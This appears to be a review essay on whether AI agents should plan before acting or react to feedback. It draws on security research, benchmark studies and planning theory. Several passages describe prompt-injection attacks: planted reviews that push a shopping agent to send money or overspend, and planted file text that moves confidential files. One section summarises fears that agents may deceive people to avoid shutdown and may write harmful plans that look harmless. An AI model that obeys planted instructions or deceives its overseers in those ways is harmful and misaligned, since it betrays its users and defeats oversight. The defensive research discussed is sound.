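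The security argument holds even if the plan is no cheaper or better. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that attackers will go on fooling language models. They point out that more than a decade of research has not solved the problem of images that fool image-recognition systems. So they look for systems that stay safe even when the model inside them is fooled. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

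A fixed list of actions satisfies only part of this rule. Suppose an assistant that organises a user's files commits in advance to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Text planted in a file can't make it run any other command. But if a model that reads the files also fills in the details of each command, the planted text can still get the assistant to find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

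Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore also isolate whichever model reads the untrusted text. To email this month's invoices to the accounts department, their agent gives each file to a separate model, which can only answer whether that file contains an invoice. A hostile file can be wrongly included, but it can't affect what happens to the other files. If the task needs text instead of a yes or no, the isolated model stores the text in a named variable. The planner can tell the email tool to send the variable's contents without seeing them, and ordinary software inserts them when the call runs. In the most general version, the planner writes a complete program that calls both tools and isolated models, as in CaMeL, a system from 2025.

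Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also estimate, but do not measure, how much usefulness ten applications would lose under their designs. They expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because the contents of a message should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. Telling the user's regular collaborators about a holiday requires an unknown number of messages, but a plan with a loop can handle that.

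They are less optimistic about an agent that answers questions from a database. Such an agent normally runs a query, checks whether the result answers the question, and tries another if it doesn't. They write that "cutting the feedback loop" makes the agent less useful, since it can no longer tell whether it has enough data. In their safest design, a coding assistant would also lose the examples and explanations that programmers rely on, because it sees only a formal description of other people's code.

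### Why ReAct may be the wrong default on the web

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend the security argument to web agents. They acknowledge that ReAct became the default there because it works on existing websites with little extra engineering, but they consider it the wrong default because web pages combine content from many sources. A shopping page mixes the seller's description with customer reviews, advertisements and the site's own recommendations, and an attacker can post a review without breaking into anything. A ReAct agent reads all of this as it chooses its next click, often while logged in to the user's account. It can't simply skip the untrusted parts, because tasks such as comparing reviews require reading them.

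An attacker can take over an agent's sequence of actions, for instance by getting a shopping agent to log in to the user's bank and send money. A second kind of attack leaves the agent on its task but makes the result worse. If the user wants headphones for under $200, a planted review might persuade the agent to ignore the budget and buy a $2,000 pair. Writing the whole program beforehand prevents only the first kind, since planted text can still affect a value or determine which of the existing branches runs.

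Piet and colleagues doubt that anyone can make the ReAct loop itself safe. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads, but determined attackers get past such training, and in a ReAct loop the data is supposed to influence the next action. A monitor that blocks suspicious actions needs rules for every situation, and when no rule applies it has to ask a person, who may approve out of habit. They also think hiding all untrusted text from the model is impractical, because so many tasks require reading it. Choudhary and colleagues' filtered design lost very little, which counts against this last point.

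Their alternative, "compile-and-execute", produces a branching plan. A coding model reads the user's request and a description of the functions a website offers, such as searching its catalogue or adding a product to the cart. It writes a program, tests it against invented responses and revises it as often as necessary before seeing anything from the live site. The program is then fixed, and an interpreter runs it. Isolated models may classify or extract text along the way, provided their answers fit a format declared in advance. Piet and colleagues also see waste in ReAct because it works out the same checkout procedure again for every purchase, whereas a compiled program can be stored and reused.

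### What the WebArena analysis counted

Piet and colleagues then considered how many web tasks such a program could handle. Six annotators judged whether someone could write the program in advance for each of the 860 tasks in the team's version of WebArena, using only the user's request and the description of the site's functions. They assumed that every site had a complete set of typed, trustworthy functions.

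| Class | What the task requires | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Ordinary code | Add the best headphones under $200 to the cart | 699 (81%) |
| Safe with influence | A fixed program that calls isolated models | Delete negative reviews | 161 (19%) |
| Replan needed | Steps that depend on instructions found during the task | Do everything my emails ask me to do | 0 |

So every task was compatible with a program written in advance, and 81% needed no language model while the program ran. That share was 91% on GitLab, where programmers share code and most information is already in labelled fields. On Wikipedia, only two of the 23 tasks needed no model, because facts such as a person's birthplace usually have to be extracted from prose.

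These figures reflect Piet and colleagues' judgment that a suitable program could exist. They didn't run an agent, so the figures don't show how often a current model would write such a program correctly. Choudhary and colleagues' branching plans solved 13% of tasks on WebArena's actual pages, without those ideal functions.

Only one annotator labelled each site's tasks before the group discussed them, so the analysis doesn't show how often independent judges would agree on the classification. The absence of tasks that need replanning may also partly reflect how people write benchmarks. A benchmark task needs an answer that a program can check, which probably favours requests whose steps are clear from the start over ordinary requests like "Sort out whatever is in my inbox", which are hard to mark.

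Piet and colleagues regard the shortage of typed tools on websites as their main finding. A typed tool such as "send email" does the same thing every time, but a click at given screen coordinates might open a product page, buy the product or delete it, depending on what is on the screen. Many buttons also don't appear until the agent has clicked on something else. A planner that hasn't seen the pages therefore can't write a reliable program out of clicks, and few websites offer enough typed tools to replace them. WebArena's forum site provides 16 functions for other programs to call, which are enough for only 33% of its 129 tasks. GitLab provides hundreds, but some tasks still require its web pages.

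They call this "an infrastructure problem, not a modeling problem" and want websites or developers to supply the missing tools. But better tools wouldn't make ReAct safe. Even if every tool worked perfectly, an agent could still read an instruction in a product review and follow it by putting the wrong product in the cart.

### When the plan doesn't fit what the agent finds

A plan written in advance can still fail on the real website. Piet and colleagues give two examples. In one, a user asks for "furnture" products, and the program searches for that exact spelling, finds nothing and stops. In the other, a program searches for a "COVID location tracker" and finds nothing because the project's description doesn't contain the word "tracker". In both cases, a ReAct agent would notice the empty result and try different words. A compiled program does so only if it already includes a second search.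 A task can therefore count as compatible in the WebArena analysis even if the program a model writes for it fails.

They think better compilers can deal with much of this. The compiler could ask the user about anything ambiguous before it starts, such as whether "my projects" means the ones they created or the ones assigned to them. Developers could train models to write programs that retry with broader searches. For tasks that are harmless to repeat, the system could run several versions of the program and keep the best result. These measures all help with problems that someone can foresee, such as a misspelt search term, but an unfamiliar error message is harder to foresee.

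If the program fails unexpectedly, handing the task to an ordinary ReAct agent would bring back the original security problem. Piet and colleagues suggest stopping and reporting the error, or writing a new program from a typed error code and the user's clarification, without showing the compiler any text from the site. They would let a ReAct agent take over only with the user's permission and with restricted powers, such as read-only access.

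They also accept that ReAct is better for sites whose structure changes often, tasks that involve a lot of exploration, and work across many websites that nobody has prepared tools for. This is a considerable concession, since not knowing where to look is often why people want a web agent.

### Reading the plan before it runs

A finished plan can also be checked before the agent acts on it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a guide for developers, suggests adding a verifier between the planner and the executor. The verifier can be a person, a second language model or a program that checks the plan against fixed rules. This check matters most for actions that nobody can undo. If the verifier is a model, the guide recommends giving it different instructions from the planner's, or using a different model, so that it is less likely to repeat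 the planner's mistakes.

The usual alternative is to have the user approve each sensitive action as it comes up. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that non-experts don't understand many computer commands. Reading one plan should be easier than answering 20 requests, and the plan shows how the steps fit together.

But a plan approved in advance leaves out whatever the planner doesn't yet know. In the invoice example, the user would approve a transfer of "the amount shown" to "the account shown" without knowing whether the account belongs to the plumber. They would have to approve the transfer again once the values were known, and Del Rosario and colleagues recommend a pause for human approval before financial transactions. Length is another difficulty, since few users would carefully read one of Foerster and colleagues' desktop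 plans, with its dozens of branches.

Approval also takes time, and the last hotel room may be booked while the agent waits. Del Rosario and colleagues write that a fixed plan's rigidity is useful for security and predictability but "becomes a bug" if the plan is flawed and the agent can't replan. If the agent can replan, someone has to check the new plan too, or the first approval doesn't mean much.

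### Keeping prediction apart from action

Some researchers want a deeper separation because they worry about the AI system itself, not only about attackers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) fear that very capable agents will acquire goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown, and deceive people to pursue them. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world but doesn't try to change it.

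The system would have two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the available data D and assigns each theory θ a probability. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates how likely Y is across all the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, θ) P(θ | D)

Each question has only one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for the effect it might have on people. A real system would only approximate this, and Bengio and colleagues treat dealing with the resulting errors as a major part of the remaining research.

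Unlike an open-loop planner, a Scientist AI can study as many observations as its users like, but it doesn't act on them. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn the system into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out its answer, and "continuously feeding the AI with the observations that follow from each of its actions". This would close the loop and undo much of what makes the system safe.

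They argue that society could have many of the benefits of AI without agents. A Scientist AI could propose hypotheses and work out which experiment would best distinguish between them. But they acknowledge that agency "would be required to perform many of the tasks that humans execute". They don't estimate how much capability would be lost, and the proposal is a research plan with no system to test. Somebody would still have to run the experiments and add the results to the data, so Gwern's argument about human delay fully applies.

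Their other main use for the system gives up much less. A Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for an ordinary closed-loop agent, estimating the probability that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking those above a set threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and separate software compares the forecast with the limits before allowing the installation. The agent keeps its feedback, and the drawbacks are the extra computing and the safe actions that the guardrail wrongly blocks. These drawbacks could be large, as Bengio and colleagues think the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a more formal paper that Bengio co-wrote, also allows the predictor to be used inside an agent. Its guarantees concern goals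 that might arise within the predictor, and don't cover everything the larger system might do.

In Drexler's *The open agency model*, several generative models propose plans for a goal, other models criticise and compare them, and people use those assessments to choose. Separate agents then carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline. Independent monitors watch the results and guide changes to the plan. This is replanning rather than open-loop planning, because the planners get feedback, though it passes through other systems first.

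Drexler thinks the loss would be small for work such as building a factory or developing a drug. Separate people already plan, manage, carry out and audit these projects, and he sees little to gain from merging their roles into one system. He adds that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", because every role could go to a highly capable model. He grants that a single agent may be more efficient at narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving a car. He bases his arguments on how human organisations work and offers no measurements.

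Readers of the essay disagreed. One thought that designs with people in the loop wouldn't lose much compared with a single agent, since thinking doesn't require wanting anything. Another suspected that a closer technical comparison might show the opposite of what Drexler claims about costs. A third objected to choosing among finished plans, arguing that the people who oversee a planner need a feedback loop too. Even if they could pick the best of four billion (about 2³²) proposals, their choice would convey only 32 bits of information about what they want, while a serious plan contains thousands of bytes. If they instead compared two drafts at a time, with revisions after each comparison, they would convey one bit per round, or about two billion bits over four billion drafts.

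The reader who questioned the costs also doubted that reading a plan is enough to ensure that it's safe. A capable model could write a harmful plan that looks harmless, so overseers would need to examine what happened inside the model while it was planning. Drexler suggests that people reject poorly explained plans, but that wouldn't catch a deceptive plan with a good explanation.

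## The case that feedback gets too much credit

Sceptics accept that closed-loop agents often score well, but doubt that the observations are the reason. An agent that receives feedback usually gets other help too. Its prompt may contain worked examples of the same kind of task, it may have several attempts, or a program outside the model may reject its wrong answers. Any of these can raise the score even if the model learns nothing from the results of its actions. If they account for most of the gain, a developer could cut the planner off from those results, keep the other help and see only a small drop in score.

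Much of the early evidence comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which tested models from 2023 and 2024. Two experiments from 2026 compared planning with acting on puzzles whose descriptions contain everything an agent needs to know.

### Examples in the prompt

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on ALFWorld's simulated chores with two worked examples in each prompt, both of the same type of chore as the test. For instance, an agent that had to put a soap bottle in the toilet might first read an example of putting a spray bottle on the toilet.

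In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Kambhampati, Mudit Verma and Siddhant Bhambri changed one part of these prompts at a time. In one test, they moved the reasoning in the examples to the start, before the first action. In another, they replaced it with a placebo, a stock phrase about working step by step. In a third, they swapped both examples for examples of a different chore. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), the journal version of the study, added an agent whose examples contained no reasoning. The table gives the journal version's ALFWorld scores. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games each and the other two played 60.

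| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| No reasoning | 34.3% | 44.0% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| All reasoning at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Placebo reasoning | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Examples of a different chore | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

Three of the four models did better when the reasoning came all at once, so they apparently didn't need to reason after each observation. GPT-4 did best with no written reasoning. The placebo results are more mixed than the researchers suggest, since Claude lost almost half its successes.

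The effect of the examples is much clearer. When the two examples showed a different chore from the one being tested, every model failed almost every game, although the chores share most of their actions. Smaller changes could also sharply lower some models' scores. When the examples used synonyms such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 27.6% to 1.6%, though GPT-3.5 Instruct hardly changed. GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 52% to 9% when its examples showed how to move one object and the test required it to move two. On the WebShop shopping tasks, Bhambri and colleagues found that ReAct scored below 8% with every model, compared with the 40% that Yao and colleagues had reported. Bhambri and colleagues had drawn their shopping requests at random, and suspect that the requests in the original test were more like its examples.

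They conclude that the models were mostly imitating the examples. This undermines the claim that ReAct's written reasoning made the difference, but it doesn't show that agents can do without feedback. Every version, including those that failed, received every observation. For these models, observations were far from enough without a close example to copy. Nobody tested a model with good examples and no observations, and it would have struggled in a house where it didn't know which cabinet held the soap.

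Some of the failures may also have had little to do with planning. GPT-4o scored zero in every version of the ALFWorld test because it added explanations that the game couldn't read as commands. Examples that match the task teach a model the expected format as well as the solution.

### Repeated attempts and an outside checker

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 propose a solution, receive criticism and try again, for up to 15 rounds. They gave it 100 problems of each of four kinds. The first was the Game of 24, the arithmetic puzzle that Kim and colleagues also used. In graph colouring, the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, a robot arm moves blocks one at a time until the stacks match a given arrangement.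 Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its terms disguised, which makes it harder for a model to rely on solutions from its training data.

In some versions the criticism came from GPT-4 itself, and in others from a sound verifier, a program that accepts every correct solution and no incorrect ones. For Blocksworld, the verifier checks that each action in the plan is possible at the point where it occurs and that the blocks end up in the right places. GPT-4 then received either a message that the plan was wrong or a description of its first error. In a final version, GPT-4 received no feedback, only the original prompt again, until the verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

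| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 criticises itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Verifier reports only that the answer is wrong | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Verifier reports the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Verifier with 15 fresh attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Verifier with 25 fresh attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

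Self-criticism lowered the score on three of the puzzles, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate check, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. It judged ordinary Blocksworld plans more accurately, and its criticism helped there.

A verifier raised the score on every puzzle. On three of them, 25 fresh attempts did better than 15 rounds of detailed criticism. Each fresh attempt also takes less compute, because the prompt doesn't grow with a record of earlier failures. But when Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers instead of using the verifier, the scores were about the same as for a single attempt.

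Blocksworld is an exception that they pass over too quickly. They write that the three levels of criticism they tried made "very little difference", but knowing the first error raised the Blocksworld score from 60% to 87%, while 15 fresh attempts solved only 68% of the problems. If GPT-4 had had a 40% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, 15 attempts would have solved 1 − 0.6¹⁵, or more than 99.9%. There must therefore have been many problems that it had almost no chance of solving however often it guessed, and criticism helped it solve some of them. Perhaps a model that knows which move failed can keep the good part of its plan, whereas a wrong sum gives it nothing to build on.

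Other results also favour feedback. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) had models turn ordinary descriptions of planning problems into formal ones. It found that feedback significantly improved the formal versions, though simple feedback could work as well as detailed checking. Simhadri's *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* compared ways of improving a ReAct agent that ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, including repeated sampling. Reflexion, in which the agent reflects on a failed attempt before trying again, was the most accurate on tool-heavy benchmarks. Unlike a second look at an arithmetic puzzle, a second search can bring in facts that the first one missed.

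A verifier also provides feedback, but it suits separated designs because it checks a plan before the agent acts and can return a verdict without exposing the planner to untrusted text. However, it needs the rules and the starting state. These are easy to give a program for block-stacking problems, and tests and compilers do a similar job for software. But no program can determine in advance whether the first search result in a user's mailbox will have an attachment.

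### Blocksworld inside a simulator

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares writing a complete plan with acting step by step in Blocksworld. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had 180 seconds for each of 102 problems from a planning competition. In the "direct" version, the model wrote a complete plan. In the "agentic" version, it moved blocks in a simulator, which returned the new arrangement after every move. The agent could also ask for a list of legal moves, go back to the start, or have a complete plan checked.

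| | Direct | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 65 (63.7%) | 68 (66.7%) |
| Ran out of time | 37 | 28 |
| Gave up | 0 | 6 |
| Tokens per problem | 28,000 | 170,000 |
| Tokens per solved problem | 45,000 | 255,000 |

The direct version, which did not see the result of each move, scored 3 points lower than the agent, a drop of 4%, but the agent used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. Each version ran only once on each problem, so a difference of three problems could easily be chance. The agent lost some of its lead by giving up on six problems that it judged impossible, four of which the direct version solved. However, it found a 186-action plan for a problem that neither the direct version nor Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved. Fast Downward solved 87 of the 102 problems overall.

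However, the direct version had more help than a blind plan would. Whenever a validator rejected its plan, the software cleared the conversation and prompted the model again, until time ran out. The model received no information about the error, or even about the failure, but the system as a whole received a pass or fail result on every attempt.

The median number of attempts on the 65 problems the direct version solved was two, so without those retries it would have solved at most 32 of them. A single unchecked plan per problem would therefore have solved no more than 31%, less than half the agent's score. The agent could also start again, so some of its successes presumably came from later attempts. The 3-point gap is best read as how much seeing every move adds for a system that already has a checker and plenty of retries.

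Both versions also produce a finished plan that a robot would still have to carry out. The agentic version sees the results of simulated moves, in which the arm never drops a block. The experiment therefore tests a way of writing plans, and a plan from either version could then run open loop.

Göbel and colleagues think the simulator helped so little because it shows that a move is legal but not whether it brings the goal closer. They contrast this with a failing software test, which points to a specific fault. The model has to judge its own progress, and its mistaken decisions to give up suggest that it does this badly. The researchers also suspect that the model was partly recalling Blocksworld solutions from its training. If it were using the feedback to reason its way to better plans, they would have expected shorter ones, but seeing every move didn't shorten the plans on the 49 problems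 that both versions and Fast Downward solved.

### Agents that could look but rarely did

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) reports that its agents did much worse than planners that received no feedback.

The researchers wrote 50 tasks, 40 of which had a solution. The tasks involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, delivering packages, assigning traffic to servers and assigning patients to hospital beds. Four models attempted them both as planners and as agents. Planners received a full description and wrote a complete plan, using one of six prompting methods. Agents acted one step at a time, using ReAct or one of two extensions of it. ReAct had or tied for the highest agent score with every model. All scores are for the 40 solvable tasks.

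| Model | Complete plan, simplest prompt | Complete plan, best prompt | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |

The best planner solved 77.5% of the tasks and the best agent 40%, so the penalty is negative, at −37.5 points. Comparing the best scores slightly favours the planners, because there were six planning methods and only three agent methods. But the planners also did better on average across all methods and models, at 38% to 21%. The agents also cost more, at about 3 cents per attempt compared with less than 1 cent for the planners.

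An agent had to collect the rules, the objects and the starting position through tool calls. After each action, the environment confirmed only that the action had worked. To see what had changed, the agent had to use another call to request the current state, but the call limit allowed a check before every action in the shortest possible plan.

In one of the server tasks, the agent has to move all the traffic to one server and switch off the other. If it tries to switch off the second server while some traffic is still there, it breaks a rule and the attempt ends immediately. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues treated every such error this way because an impossible action could be dangerous in a real data centre or hospital. Misspelt names and similar slips only produced an error message.

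The agents could have avoided many of these errors by checking the state first. Their instructions warned them that one invalid move would end the attempt, and advised them to request the state if unsure. They did so before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the attempts that included any action, they never requested the state. About two-thirds of attempts at solvable tasks ended with an invalid action.

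Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each action before it ran, didn't help. Invalid actions ended 66% of attempts with the critic, against 67% for plain ReAct, and another 15% ran out of calls because each rejected proposal used one up. The critic worked from the same history as the agent and couldn't request the state either, so it had little basis for spotting a mistaken belief. Stechly and colleagues had found a similar weakness in GPT-4's criticism of its own answers.

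Acting didn't help models recognise impossible tasks either. Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, for instance because the only truck in a city was missing. The planners recognised this in 9.2% of their attempts and the agents in 8.3%. Most of the agents' other attempts ended when they tried an invalid action.

### Why acting made things worse

The failure to look can't fully explain the gap, because the planners looked only at the description. The agents could have matched them by collecting the same information, writing a complete plan and then carrying it out, since every successful plan fit within the call limit.

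Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues blame what they call "overconfident commitment". In their view, the agents started acting before they had a complete plan, and relied on beliefs about the current state that they rarely checked. The differences between the puzzles fit this explanation. In Blocksworld, where an early move can easily obstruct a later one, success fell from 30% for planners to 7% for agents. In the ball-carrying tasks, which mostly repeat a simple pattern, it fell only from 46% to 38%. But the explanation is still a conjecture, because the study didn't include an agent that had to write a full plan before its first action.

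The agents may also have known less than the planners. The task overview summarized the starting position, but agents needed four calls, including the state request, to get the complete description. An agent that chose not to make the state request may have been working with incomplete information.

The rule that one invalid action meant failure probably accounts for much of the rest. It applied to complete plans too, and between 46% and 64% of them contained an invalid action, depending on the prompting method. But the rule took away a closed-loop agent's main advantage, which is that it can notice a mistake and recover. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that an environment that only reported the error would favour the agents. They recommend having a validator block invalid actions before they run, which would give agents a chance to recover, but they didn't test how well agents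 would use it.

In Göbel and colleagues' Blocksworld test, the agent automatically received the new arrangement of blocks and could start again after a mistake. It did slightly better than the direct planner. The studies used different models, so comparing them directly is risky, but acting one step at a time probably did less harm than the combination of optional observations and fatal errors.

The age of the models is another reason for caution. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose four models that don't reason at length before answering, because researchers had designed the prompting methods for such models. All four are well behind today's models. Models that do reason at length write better complete plans. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models' plans for 93 problems, without giving the models feedback. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved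 63.4% with extended thinking and 58.1% without it, and Gemini 2 Flash solved 35.5% with it and 23.7% without it. A reasoning model might also think a task through before its first action, or check the state more often, and either would narrow the gap between planning and acting.

Each combination of model and method ran only once on each task. With 40 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the best planner runs from 65% to 90%, and for the best agent from 25% to 55%. These intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the main result. But none of the differences between prompting methods remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

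### Puzzles without surprises

These results show that an agent with access to feedback won't necessarily use it, so an agent with a tool for checking the state may act almost as blindly as one without it. Benchmarks that compare closed-loop agents with planners can therefore understate how much feedback helps an agent that uses it well. Developers can reduce the problem by returning the new state automatically after every action, as Göbel and colleagues' simulator did.

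But nothing unexpected can happen in the puzzles of either 2026 experiment. If s₀ is the starting state, aₜ is the action at step t and γ is the rule for how actions change the state, then

sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

A planner that knows the initial state s₀ and the transition function γ can calculate every later state without observing it. Observations can reveal mistakes in that calculation but can't add new facts, so a planner that made no mistakes would gain nothing from them. If a model does only slightly worse without feedback on block-stacking puzzles of this kind, that mainly shows it can keep track of the blocks.

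The planner that has to pay a plumber's invoice is in a different position, because it hasn't read the mailbox and so doesn't have s₀. So the 3-point penalty in Blocksworld and the agents' poor performance in the later study don't suggest that hiding the results will do little harm in tasks like this.

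## What feedback can be worth in principle

*Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* gives three reasons why robots struggle without feedback. The language model may write a wrong plan, the robot may fail to carry out a correct one, and the surroundings may change unpredictably. The first problem comes from the planner, but the other two come from the task, as does missing information, such as the contents of a mailbox the planner hasn't read. An ideal planner, which never makes a mistake in reasoning, would do worse without feedback only because of the task.

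### Ranking the designs

In the block puzzles, each state followed from the last one and the action. To allow for chance, the equation needs another term, wₜ, for anything the planner can't predict:

sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ, wₜ)

After each action aₜ, the environment returns an observation oₜ. The history before step t is hₜ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), where o₀ is what the planner sees at the start. The designs differ in how an action can depend on that history.

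- In a blind plan, the planner chooses a₁, a₂ and so on from o₀ alone. Li and colleagues write this as π(aₜ | o₀).
- In a branching plan, the planner writes a program β before the first action, and aₜ = β(hₜ). The program has a limited length and can test only the conditions its author included.
- In a closed-loop policy, aₜ = π(hₜ), where π can be any function of the history.

An instruction such as "transfer the amount shown" counts as one fixed action here, even though its effect depends on what the invoice says.

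Let V be the highest chance of success that a design allows on a given task. Then

V(blind) ≤ V(branching) ≤ V(closed loop)

A list of actions is a program with no conditions, and a program is a closed-loop policy that ignores any observation its conditions don't check. Moving from a list to a program, or from a program to a closed-loop policy, therefore only adds options. Extra options can't hurt an ideal agent if observing uses no resources and planted text can't fool the agent.

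According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, open and closed loops do equally well in deterministic problems such as the block puzzles, so all three values are equal there. In an uncertain world, branching plans still do as well as closed loops if the program can be as long as necessary, because an ideal planner can decide beforehand how to respond to every possible history. So an ideal agent loses nothing when its planner is separated from the results, unless the program is too short or leaves out a possible observation.

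Atanasov's robotics lecture *Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the ranking with a two-game chess match that goes to sudden death if the score is level. Suppose bold play wins half the time and loses the other half, while timid play always draws. A player who fixes both styles in advance wins the match at most 50% of the time. A player who starts boldly, and then plays timidly only when ahead, wins 62.5% of the time. Half the time they win the first game and secure the match with a draw. If they lose it, they have a 25% chance of winning both the second game and the sudden-death game, which they need to take the match.

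The blind plan scores 12.5 points lower than the closed-loop plan, a loss of 20%. A branching plan loses nothing, because the only condition it needs is "play timidly if ahead."

Knowing the first result is valuable because the best style in the second game depends on it. If timid play were best whatever the score, the player could ignore the result. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (Kreidl, 2025) describes a physician who can treat a patient immediately or order tests first. The tests take time, so they are worth ordering only if some result would change the treatment.

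### Steps that fail

The benefit of checking each step grows with the length of the task. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a blind plan of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ, and an agent that detects every failure and retries each failed step once succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − p)²)ⁿ. The table extends the earlier 20-step example (p = 0.95) to a shorter and a longer task.

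| Steps | Blind plan | Failures detected and retried once | Penalty, points | Penalty, share of closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 97.5% | 38 | 39% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 88.2% | 81 | 91% |

The blind plan has a 50% chance of completing a task of 13 or 14 steps, and the single retry raises that length to about 277 steps.

A blind plan could get the same benefit by performing every step twice, provided that repetition did no harm. This would work for opening a file but not for paying a plumber. Since a branching plan can also include retries, the penalty in the table applies only to blind plans whose steps are unsafe to repeat.

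The independence assumption matters a great deal. For example, an agent that requests a nonexistent file will fail again when it retries. If only half of retries worked, the success rate would be 77.6% for ten steps and 28.2% for fifty.

It is unclear whether real agents' failures are even roughly independent. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent might have the same chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an agent that completed half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord concluded in 2026 that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", which would give agents a better chance of completing long tasks than his first model implied.

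*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that results pooled from many tasks can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls as it works on a task. Agents fail early on hard tasks, so the attempts that last longest are mostly on easy ones. The average failure rate therefore falls over time even if the rate within each task is constant.

### Facts the planner doesn't have

A planner can also lack facts that retrying won't provide. Suppose a web task has ten yes-or-no unknowns, such as whether a cookie banner covers the page and whether the user is already logged in. These can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so a branching plan with a separate path for each combination needs up to 1,024 paths.

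If the agent can deal with each unknown separately, it needs only ten local fallbacks. The program closes the banner if there is one, logs in if necessary, and returns to the same main path each time. Foerster and colleagues' desktop plans, with about 40 branches each, must also handle unknowns separately, since 40 yes-or-no unknowns have about a trillion combinations.

Local fallbacks aren't enough when the answers interact. Whether to book a particular hotel may depend on the combination of the flight time, the room price and a colleague's plans. A program can still store the answers and apply a rule to all of them, which usually takes far less code than a path for every combination. The planner also has to know which ten questions to ask, which is harder.

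### The adaptivity gap

In *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008) studied how much an ideal planner can lose by fixing its choices in advance. The planner packs a bag of limited capacity. It knows each item's value and the probabilities of its possible sizes, but learns the actual size only when it puts the item in. Packing stops when an item doesn't fit, and that item earns nothing. The same mathematics describes choosing which jobs to run before a deadline when nobody knows exactly how long each will take.

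A nonadaptive policy is a fixed order of items, which makes it a blind plan. An adaptive policy chooses each item after seeing how much room is left. The adaptivity gap is the largest possible ratio between the expected values of the best adaptive policy and the best nonadaptive one:

gap = sup over all instances I of ADAPT(I) / NONADAPT(I)

In one of their examples, a bag has a capacity of 1 and there are three items of equal value. The first takes up 0.2 or 0.6, with equal probability. The second always takes up 0.8, and the third takes up 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability. The best fixed order packs an average of 1.5 items. An adaptive packer starts with the first item, then adds the second if it fits or tries the third if it doesn't. This packs an average of 1.75 items, so the fixed order packs 14% fewer.

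Dean and colleagues proved that the gap for this problem is at most 4. The best fixed order therefore always earns at least a quarter of what the best adaptive policy earns, so the penalty can't exceed 75%. The worst example they found had a gap close to 1.25, or a penalty of about 20%. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, found cases with a gap of about 1.37, or a penalty of about 27%. The worst possible penalty is therefore between about 27% and 75%.

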